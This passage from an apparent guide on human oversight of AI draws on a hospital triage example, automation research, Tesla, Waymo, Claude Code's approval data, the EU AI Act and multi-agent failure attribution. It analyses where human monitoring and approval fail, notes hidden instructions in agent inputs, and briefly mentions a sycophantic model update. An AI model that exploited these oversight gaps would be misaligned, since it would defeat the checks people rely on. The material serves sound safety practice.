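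The finding that people rely on AI more when checking it takes more effort is more likely to carry over to routine work than any particular percentage. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, agrees with the maze experiments, reporting that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to corroborate. The hospital can use the research to choose a remedy, but it has to measure the size of the effect with its own staff.

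### Choosing letters for a first judgement

Suppose the hospital asks the nurse for a first judgement, and each one takes two minutes. Doing this for all 1,000 letters would take 33 hours a week, most of her working time. Doing it only for 200 borderline letters, whose scores fall just below the threshold, would take 6.7 hours.

The experiment by Bansal and colleagues shows the appeal of having people check the outputs on which an AI is less confident. For each kind of review, the AI made eight mistakes on 50 items, and seven of them were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. Checking that half would have covered nearly all of the mistakes.

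The hospital's software makes more of its mistakes confidently because the risk model's score is based on the form rather than the letter. A missing page or skipped symptoms can therefore leave the score far below the threshold. About half of the five urgent letters the software misses each week have faulty forms. Suppose two of the five are among the 200 borderline letters and three are among the 700 other letters without a flag. The nurse could judge every borderline letter correctly and still miss those three.

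She should therefore also give a first judgement on a random sample of the 700. A sample of 50 takes 100 minutes, which brings the total to 8.3 hours a week. The sample would include one of the three urgent letters only about once every five weeks, so it would help few patients directly. Its main purpose is to show how many urgent letters the software is missing with high confidence, and whether that number is rising.

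Suppose a fault such as the new letter template raises the number of urgent letters among the 700 from 3 to 12. Over four weeks, the sample would contain an average of 3.4 urgent letters instead of 0.9. If the hospital investigates whenever the nurse finds three or more in four weeks, it would have about a two-thirds chance of noticing the fault in that time. Without a fault, it would still investigate in about 6 percent of four-week periods. These figures assume that the nurse recognises every urgent letter in the sample.

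The nurse has to judge the scanned letter rather than the form, because the form may contain the error she is supposed to find. Her screen should mix the borderline and random letters and hide the scores until she has decided. Otherwise she would know which letters the software rated safe, and might read those less carefully. If the sample reveals a fault, the hospital can ask for a first judgement on all 900 unflagged letters until it has repaired the software. That would take 30 hours a week, so the hospital needs to have a second nurse available.

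## Judging whether human oversight works as a safeguard

The hospital's plan for a software fault relies on a second nurse who can step in and read hundreds of letters without the software's help. A person like her can prevent harm from an AI system only if five conditions hold:

- she notices that something is wrong;
- she understands the problem well enough to choose the right response;
- she has time to act before the harm occurs;
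- she has the authority and the means to overrule or stop the system;
- she can still do the task herself.

The safeguard fails if any one of the five conditions is missing. If each condition held in 90 percent of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in 59 percent.

### The ironies of automation

Engineers knew about these difficulties long before modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed industrial plants and aircraft in which a machine does the routine work and a person takes over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate, which are often the hardest.

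Taking over suddenly is difficult because physical skill fades without practice. A formerly expert operator may overcorrect and then be unable to tell whether the plant or his own action caused the trouble. He also lacks a current picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture, but someone responding to an emergency has to act with very little information.

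Watching for the emergency is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention to a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

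She recommends regular practice, either by controlling the real process for part of each shift or on a simulator. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. If a failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic. She argues from earlier studies rather than an experiment, and a fault in the nurse's letters can wait longer than one in a reactor. But a nurse who takes over in the middle of a fault still has to find out which letters it affected and what her colleague has already done.

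### Drivers who stop watching the road

Driver-assistance systems provide evidence on whether people notice a problem. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA reviewed 956 reported crashes in an investigation of Autopilot that it closed in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or other obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. Investigators found 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. In 19 of these it was visible for ten seconds or more, which is longer than the operator in Tempe would have had.

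NHTSA concluded that Tesla's measures for keeping drivers engaged were too weak for what Autopilot allowed drivers to do. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and controls, and NHTSA then opened a new investigation into whether the recall was adequate.

The investigation shows that drivers behind the wheel did not always pay attention. It cannot show how often their attention failed, because the agency studied crashes and not the trips on which drivers corrected the system in time. Some of the drivers who crashed might also have looked away in an ordinary car. Comparing the two would require the number of miles driven with and without Autopilot on similar roads.

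### An alarm that was usually wrong

An alarm can direct a busy person's attention, but people learn to ignore one that is usually wrong. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested sepsis prediction software from the company Epic on records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the alarm threshold tested, the software would have raised an alarm in 18 percent of the stays. It missed 67 percent of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had the condition.

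Staff would therefore have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had already recognised many of the sepsis cases. The software identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients it flagged. A doctor who dismissed an alarm without checking the patient would usually have been right, which makes it hard to keep checking each one.

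The study measured the software's predictions but not how staff responded to them, so it is evidence of a heavy burden, not of fatigue. It also covers only one hospital system and a version of the software that Epic has since revised. A hospital that wants to rely on an alarm should ask for the same figures for its own patients, including how often staff learn something new from the alarm.

### Routine approval of a coding agent's commands

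Coding agents often ask a person for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate had reached 97 percent by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

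The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude asked them to approve, which is more revealing than their responses to commands, because most commands are safe. A plan gives people something to judge, and they can give it more attention because they receive fewer requests. However, people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap between the rates for plans and commands does not measure carelessness.

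Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind its "auto mode", which decides without asking the user. The published totals imply these results:

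| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the commands, and the classifier caught 89 percent. The testers would also have been a poor backup for the classifier. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, which would have raised the share blocked from 89 to 89.6 percent.

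Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue would explain the decline, but people who approve everything quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests. Testers may have been less careful because mistakes in the test environment could not damage their own projects, although knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product and used the results to justify making it the default. The 13.6 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate for programmers protecting their own data, but it is strong evidence that asking people to approve a command does not ensure that they check it.

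Many users had already turned off approval requests. Anthropic found that 25 percent of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them altogether. An organisation that relies on human approval should find out how many people have turned off the requests. It can also ask for approval less often. The hospital, for example, could require approval only for actions its agent could not easily undo.

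### Reviewer capacity in San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced this check as a precaution early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

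Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car needed outside help to proceed. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakenly reports this as the number of cars. Waymo points out that congestion and other factors caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the backlog's effect by an unknown amount.

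According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of two hours and 36 minutes on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city's records are incomplete because staff were dealing with the emergency. The city also finds it difficult to separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut. Soon after 2:20 pm, well before the surge in requests, firefighters encountered a Waymo blocking traffic, so the backlog cannot explain every obstruction.

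Waymo (2026) reported in February that it had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one worker for every 43 cars, which may be plenty on a normal day, but during a power cut many cars need help at once for the same reason. Waymo does not state in its filing how many requests arrived that evening or how many workers were there to answer them, so outsiders cannot calculate the shortage.

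#### How fast a queue grows

An invented example shows how quickly a small shortage becomes a long wait. Ten reviewers who each need two minutes per request can handle 300 requests an hour. If 400 arrive every hour, the queue grows by 100 an hour:

waiting requests = (arrivals per hour − capacity per hour) × hours

waiting time for a new request = waiting requests / capacity per hour

After one hour, 100 requests are waiting. The reviewers handle 300 an hour, so a new request has to wait 20 minutes. After two hours, the wait is 40 minutes. If arrivals then fall to 200 an hour, the reviewers need another two hours to clear the queue.

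Reviewers also need spare capacity when demand is below 300 requests an hour, because requests arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. A standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and widely varying review times, gives an average wait of about 25 seconds at 240 requests an hour and about five minutes at 290. An organisation that staffs for average demand will therefore have long waits even without an emergency.

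To keep up with 400 requests an hour, the organisation could employ 14 reviewers or cut the number of requests by a quarter. The reviewers could also spend 90 seconds on each request instead of two minutes, which would raise their capacity to exactly 400 an hour. Waiting times would look much better, but the reviewers might approve requests they had not properly examined. A report on capacity should therefore include how many errors the reviewers catch at the faster pace.

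#### What Waymo changed

Philip Koopman, who had reconstructed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests.

Fewer requests will shorten the queue but also reduce the number of human checks. That reduction matters little if remote workers almost always told the cars to go ahead, but it could matter a great deal if they often told cars to wait. Waymo did not report in its filing how often they did so. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo also said that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but KQED reports that its representative could not say how many staff it had added.

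The city had an earlier warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. Since 1 July 2026, a California law has required companies to provide a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds, a limit that outsiders can test.

### Understanding the problem and having the power to act

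A remote worker's quick answer is useful only if it is correct. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes an NTSB investigation of a Waymo that relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and passed a stopped school bus with its stop sign extended. The senator's office asks whether the worker had an American driving licence and whether the images arrived late, but does not establish that either factor contributed to the mistake.

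Waymo had told the senator that its cars can reject a remote worker's suggestion. In this case the car did not, so the person and the software failed to correct each other. All seven companies the senator's office questioned refused to say how often remote workers help their cars. Without that number, a few known mistakes could mean either a high error rate or a very low one.

A person may also understand the problem but lack the power to solve it. San Francisco's dispatchers knew a car was blocking an ambulance, but they depended on Waymo to move the car. Some OpenAI testers had doubts about the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but the company released it anyway. In the hospital, the nurse needs permission to stop the software without first proving it is faulty. Managers should also decide who will do the extra reading, because a nurse who has to do it all herself has a reason to leave the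 software running.

### Losing the skill to work without AI

Recent medical research gives some support to Bainbridge's warning about fading skills. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous).

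The researchers compared examinations that doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. This estimate is very uncertain, and the drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the result does not come from beginners who had never learned to work without help.

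The study was observational, and loss of skill is only one possible explanation. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. Counting the examinations with AI, the number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to work with AI for several months and others to continue without it, then test both groups without AI.

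Even a moderate loss of skill would matter when the software fails. Suppose the hospital's nurse once found 90 percent of urgent letters unaided, and her detection rate then fell by about a fifth, as in Poland. She would find 71 percent and miss about 14 of the 50 urgent letters a week during an outage, instead of 5. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because reading letters and examining a bowel are different skills. The hospital can measure any actual loss by having her sort one batch of letters a month without the software and comparing the results over time.

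### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns several of these conditions into law. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
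- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as toys.

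Article 14 of the EU AI Act rightly treats automation bias as a problem, but making people aware of it is a weak remedy. Doctors with AI training still followed errors planted in ChatGPT's advice. The article also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that people must catch or a maximum number of cases one person may handle. A provider could supply a stop button and a warning about overreliance without knowing whether anyone would press the button in time. Regulators and courts will have to decide how much evidence is needed to show that people can "effectively" oversee a system.

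### Criticism of oversight rules

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and made two objections. People often cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising a wrong prediction. The policies can also allow an agency to adopt an unreliable algorithm it would otherwise have to reject, because an official makes the final decision, even if that official seldom corrects the algorithm.

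Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency went ahead.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system, such as its overseer, can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the system and its makers. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose condition they did not understand. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them in that position.

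Blaming the person nearest to a failure is sometimes fair. The operator in Tempe had stopped watching the road, and prosecutors charged her but not Uber. But punishing her alone would not have restored the second operator or the missing alert. The hospital's nurse would have a much better defence if she missed an urgent patient because a page had disappeared, but she would still look responsible if the log entry read "reviewed by nurse".

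The best reply to both critics is that oversight can prevent harm when an organisation gives people enough information and time and then tests the results. In the experiment with emissions figures, people caught most of the errors that took no specialist knowledge to spot. Removing the reviewer would not make a faulty system safer, and Anthropic, which found routine approval ineffective, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

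This reply supports human oversight only where it has been tested. It is compatible with Green's proposal, which requires evidence from such tests before a system goes into use. It answers Elish only if the organisation also accepts responsibility for its reviewers' working conditions. If tests show that people cannot catch the errors that matter, the organisation should use an automatic limit, restrict the system to safer tasks or stop using it.

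### The evidence a reviewer should demand

Whoever has to judge the hospital's safeguards can ask for evidence on each condition:

| Condition | Evidence to ask for | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse notices | The share of planted errors she catches, for each kind of error and at different times in her shift | Her rate of agreement with the software |
| She understands | Her explanation of each planted error, compared with the real fault | A training certificate |
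| She has time | Waiting times and missed errors during a simulated surge | An average for a normal month |
| She has authority | Records of when staff overruled or stopped the software, and how managers responded | A written policy that nobody has used |
| She can still do the task | Regular results from work without the software | Results from before the hospital bought it |

Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The hospital should therefore tell staff in advance that it runs drills with planted errors, and reveal afterwards which errors were planted, so that the nurse knows not to count those letters when judging how often the software really fails.

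Records of overrides can reveal a problem without a drill. Each record should contain the software's output, the nurse's decision and her reason, the time, and what eventually happened to the patient. The software misses about 20 urgent letters a month, so if the nurse changed only two unflagged letters to urgent in a month, she caught at most about 10 percent of the missed letters. A large number of overrides is not necessarily better, since she may be rejecting correct flags.

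Drills should also cover a failure of the whole system. San Francisco has asked regulators to require robotaxi companies to write emergency plans and test them with public agencies, first in tabletop exercises and then on the road if an agency requests it. SFMTA wants the requirements to increase with fleet size. The hospital could switch off its software for a morning, call in the second nurse and count how many letters the two nurses sort correctly. Until it has results from such tests, the hospital should assume in its safety calculations that the nurses catch none of the software's mistakes.

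## Detecting, investigating and reporting failures in operation

Drills test the hospital's safeguards on only a few chosen days, so staff also have to notice failures in ordinary operation, find out what caused them and decide whom to tell.

### What to monitor

Operators of conventional software usually watch its uptime (the share of time it is available) and its error rate (the share of requests that end in an error message). Neither measure would have revealed the fault with the new letter template. The software was available all week and produced a score for all 1,000 letters, but the number of urgent patients it missed rose from 5 to 15. In the incidents that Paul and Nandy studied, such silent failures took days to discover, whereas crashes took minutes.

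Vardhan recommends setting targets for the quality of predictions across the whole system, as well as checking that data is fresh, complete and in the right format. The hospital can take measurements at five levels:

| Level | What to measure | When the result is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Pages per letter, blank fields, age of test results | The same day | Plausible values that are wrong |
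| Component outputs | Match between letter and form, spread of risk scores | The same day | Errors that leave the overall pattern unchanged |
| Whole system | Flags per week, time from arrival to decision, results of test letters | Within a week | Faults that affect only a few patients |
| Human overrides | Unflagged letters that the nurse marks as urgent, flags that she rejects | Within a week | Errors that she does not notice |
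| Eventual outcomes | Diagnoses, and harm from late treatment | After weeks or months, if at all | Patients who go elsewhere |

The number of overrides is easy to misread because it depends on both how many urgent letters the software misses and how many of those the nurse catches. If she catches 90 percent, the template fault raises her overrides from about 4 to 13 or 14 a week. If she catches only 30 percent, they rise from about 1.5 to 4.5, which staff could mistake for chance. A fall in overrides might mean that the software has improved or that she has stopped checking, so staff have to compare the number with drill results.

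An alarm also has to lead to a repair, so the hospital should review every month which alarms somebody saw but nobody resolved.

### Outcomes that arrive late or only for some patients

To calculate sensitivity, the hospital must know which patients were urgent. It learns this quickly about flagged patients but late or never about the rest, the same imbalance that distorts its training data through the feedback loop. Suppose that one month after the template change, the hospital knows the outcome for all 35 urgent patients whom the software flagged in a given week, but for only 3 of the 15 it missed. Sensitivity would appear to be 35 out of 38, or 92 percent, when it is really 35 out of 50, or 70 percent.

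The share of flags that prove urgent is available sooner, but it doesn't help here because it was about 45 percent both before the template change (45 of 100) and after it (35 of 78).

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the system's own decisions affect which cases receive a label. By waiting longer, the hospital can learn the late outcomes, but not those of patients who never return. To avoid the problem, it has to have someone judge a random sample of letters, regardless of how the software handled them.

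### How long an audit takes to find a fault

Suppose a senior nurse audits a random 10 percent of letters each week without seeing which ones the software flagged as urgent. She should read the medical practice's originals, because a scan with a missing page would mislead her as well as the software. At three minutes each, the 100 letters take five hours, and about five are urgent. Staff then count how many of the urgent letters the software had flagged.

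The hospital wants to know whether sensitivity has fallen from 90 to 70 percent. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, divided equally between apparent falls and apparent rises (a two-sided 5 percent level). It also wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall to 70 percent, which statisticians call 80 percent power. An approximate formula for the number of urgent letters is:

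n = [z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The values z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84 come from the normal distribution, or bell curve, and correspond to the 5 percent level and the 80 percent power:

n = [1.96 × 0.300 + 0.84 × 0.458]² / 0.20² = 23.7

The audit needs about 24 urgent letters, which would take five weeks to collect. In that time, the software would miss about 50 more urgent patients than usual.

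The formula is unreliable for such a small sample. It treats the number of misses as if it followed a smooth curve, but the audit can find only whole numbers, and at 90 percent sensitivity it should find just two or three misses in 24 letters. The exact probabilities come from the binomial distribution:

| When the hospital raises an alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 90% sensitivity | Chance of detection at 70% sensitivity |
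|---|---|---|
| 6 or more misses in 24 urgent letters | 2.8% | 77% |
| 7 or more misses in 24 urgent letters | 0.7% | 61% |
| 7 or more misses in 29 urgent letters | 2.2% | 81% |

The two-sided level allows a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm about a fall. Setting the alarm at six misses slightly exceeds that limit, and setting it at seven detects the fault only 61 percent of the time. The hospital needs 29 urgent letters, about six weeks' worth. Both calculations assume that staff run the test once, at the end. If they test every week and stop at the first alarming result, they will get more false alarms.

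The calculations also assume that the hospital knows the old sensitivity was exactly 90 percent. If it has to estimate that figure from an earlier audit, it needs about 62 urgent letters from each period, and collecting the second set would take more than 12 weeks. Reading half of all letters would provide enough urgent ones in little more than a week, but would take 25 hours of a senior nurse's time.

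Test letters with known answers shorten the delay much more. Staff can send 29 urgent test letters through the pipeline in an afternoon, so the delay depends on how often they run the test rather than on how many urgent patients there are. If they run it every Monday, a fault that affects those letters stays hidden for at most a week.

The test letters still have to resemble current ones. Urgent letters found in the random audit are a better source of new test letters than those of recent patients who proved to be urgent. The software would have flagged most of those patients, so their letters would make the test too easy. The audit is also still necessary because it can reveal a kind of fault that nobody thought to put in a test letter.

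### Investigating a missed patient

Suppose a family doctor calls to ask why a patient with rapid weight loss has waited seven weeks. The hospital's records show that the letter had no flag and that the nurse marked it as routine. Staff should first arrange an appointment and look for other patients in the same position, and then investigate the cause.

Investigators first preserve the evidence: the paper letter, the scan, the extracted text, the form, the score, the threshold and a copy of what the nurse saw on her screen. They also record the version and settings of every component and stop any automatic deletion of logs. If they need to roll back the system to protect patients, they should copy the current one first. According to the guide *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, the European Union's AI Act similarly requires providers to investigate without delay but avoid altering evidence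 in ways that could compromise a later evaluation.

These logs contain confidential patient information. Underwood (2021), in *Nothing to Recommend It*, recommends denying engineers access to users' data by default. They may look at it in an emergency, but the system should log their access for privacy experts to review afterwards.

Staff should then put the records in chronological order, from the letter's arrival to the doctor's call. Two programs' clocks may differ by several minutes, so staff should align them using an event that both programs recorded. The timeline must include what each person could see at each moment and any recent changes to software, staffing and letters.

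Sometimes the cause of a failure lies outside the system. Underwood describes a fictional online yarn shop whose customers complain of strange recommendations while its revenue falls. The model, its training and the software around it are all working properly. Engineers compare 100,000 searches from that day with 100,000 from four weeks earlier and find that customers now want lighter yarn because the weather has turned warm. The shop's best supplier has run out of it, so the model cannot recommend what people want.

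Once they have a timeline, the hospital's staff can replay the letter with one part replaced at a time:

| What staff replace | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No flag |
| The scan, with a complete one | Flag |
| The form, with a correct one | Flag |
| The risk model, with its previous version | No flag |
| The rule for blank fields, so that "not found" no longer means "absent" | The software sends the letter to staff |

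Three of these changes would have helped the patient, so the replay does not identify a single component as the cause. It does show that going back to the previous risk model would not have helped. As with regression tests, staff should run each version, including the unchanged one, more than once.

Investigators also have to check whether somebody caused the failure deliberately. If a paper letter has two pages and the scanner's log recorded one sheet, a double feed is likely. If the log recorded two pages and the stored file has one, somebody or something removed a page later, and investigators need to find out who had access to the file. When an AI agent is involved, they should read the documents it processed and look for hidden instructions.

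A harmful action by an agent is not proof of an attack. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) labels 1,351 agent runs with the component that led to a particular action. In one group of 114 runs, it marks an attack chain in only 12. The runs come from a test collection, so this share cannot be generalised to other agents.

Finally, investigators ask why nothing stopped the error. For each safeguard, they check whether it existed, was switched on and had the information it needed, and whether anybody could act on its warning. They cannot repeat the nurse's decision because she now knows the outcome, but they can put a similar cut-off letter among other nurses' ordinary work. If seven out of ten also miss it, carelessness is a poor explanation for her mistake.

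### Tracing a failure to one agent and step

A log of several AI agents working together can run to more than 100 steps, and reading it takes expert time. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, asked whether language models could do the job. They called it failure attribution and defined its target as the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let τ be the failed run and τ(t) the same run after somebody corrects step t and the later steps adjust. Let Z be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Then:

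decisive step = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels. GPT-4o then labelled the same failures in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake.

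Reading the whole log at once was the best method for finding the agent responsible, with 53.5 percent accuracy, while reading step by step was best for finding the decisive step, with 14.2 percent. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost no decisive steps. The methods were more useful for statistics across many logs. In the largest group of logs from one system, all three correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors.

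Later methods first trace which earlier steps each step took information from, to separate the original mistake from its consequences. They include the methods in *FALAT* (2026), *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) and *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Liao and colleagues also look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress.

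| Study | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, average of both parts | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *FALAT* | Who&When, 58 from a hand-built system | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| *FALAT* | Who&When, 126 from generated systems | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, 58 from a hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, 126 from generated systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
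| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 from Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Methods have improved on Who&When, but they still name the wrong step about half the time or more. Their accuracy also depends on the model used. On the generated systems, the method by Liao and colleagues found the right step in 50 percent of cases with GPT-4o but only about 40 percent with three newer models.

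The 80.3 percent is high largely because the test is easier. As *ReCast* (2026) describes, researchers made the failures in Who&When Pro by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the runs that then failed, so each failure has a known cause. With the same model, the simplest method, reading the whole log at once, found the right step in 69.7 percent of these cases and 17.9 percent of the original ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro out of its evaluation because attribution for them is nearly solved. *CatchBench* (2026) adds that the test begins with a run that has already failed. With a silent failure, the hospital would not yet know which run to examine.

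More complete logs may help investigators find the cause of a failure as much as better attribution methods do. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures with complete records, including everything each agent had received. They judged that in at least 21 percent of the Who&When cases, nobody could reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone. In their tests, adding the inputs and a description of the system raised step accuracy from 17 to 30 percent. Letting the software rerun the system to test possible causes raised it only to 33 percent. The hospital should therefore record its agent's inputs as well as its outputs, and treat an automated attribution as a suggestion about where to look first.

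### Why "human error" and "model error" explain little

Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 5, and a fact-checking agent accepts it at step 7. Under the definition by Zhang and colleagues, the decisive error is at step 5, because correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would choose step 7, because the system could still have recovered until the checker failed. Both answers are consistent with what happened. In the hospital example, the decisive error would be the scanner's under the first definition and the nurse's under the second.

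A verdict that names one culprit thus depends partly on a rule that investigators chose in advance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead offers a test in which one failure can have several causes and the model has to propose a better action for each. Investigators should also be careful about what they leave out. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excludes failures caused solely by a search tool that always timed out, because the study is about agents' behaviour. That makes sense for the study, but a hospital would want to know why its system depended on such a tool.

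The verdict also affects the remedy. "Human error" tends to lead to more training for the nurse, and "model error" to a new model, which Vardhan describes as many teams' first reaction. Neither would bring back the missing page. An account of the contributing conditions would be more useful:

- The scanner fed two sheets at once, and nothing counted the pages.
- The software recorded a symptom it had not found as absent.
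- The nurse's screen showed the form but not the end of the letter.
- She had 200 letters to read that day, which left her just over two minutes for each.
- Managers had never tested whether she would notice a letter that broke off.

Such a list can include a person's conduct, as the NTSB's findings on the Tempe crash did, so it need not excuse somebody who behaved recklessly. A long list can also include conditions that were present that day but made no difference. Investigators should keep a condition only if a replay, a drill or other evidence suggests that changing it would have made the harm less likely. Each condition they keep then needs a repair, a person responsible for it and a date.

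### Where to report a failure

An outside report can warn other organisations that use the same software. Which failures become known depends on who has to report and what triggers the duty:

| System | What leads to a report | Who reports | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public accounts of harm or near harm involving AI | Anybody, voluntarily | Failures that never become public |
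| US vehicle reporting | Certain crashes with automated driving or driver assistance in use | Manufacturers and operators | Errors that do not end in a crash |
| US medical device reporting | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Software that is not legally a device, and harm that nobody connects with it |
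| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI | Providers | Near misses, and systems that are not high-risk |

The AI Incident Database covers the widest range of systems but relies heavily on news reports and cannot show what share of failures had no attacker. Crash reports are more systematic, because a crash is hard to overlook. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes in which the automation had been active within the previous 30 seconds. This system still depends on honest reporting. Cruise's first reports on the San Francisco crash left out that the car had dragged the woman, and NHTSA later penalised the company. Medical device reporting has the advantage of including some malfunctions that have not yet hurt anybody, though hospitals are required to report only deaths and serious injuries.

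Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73*, the provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link between the incident and its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days if somebody has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

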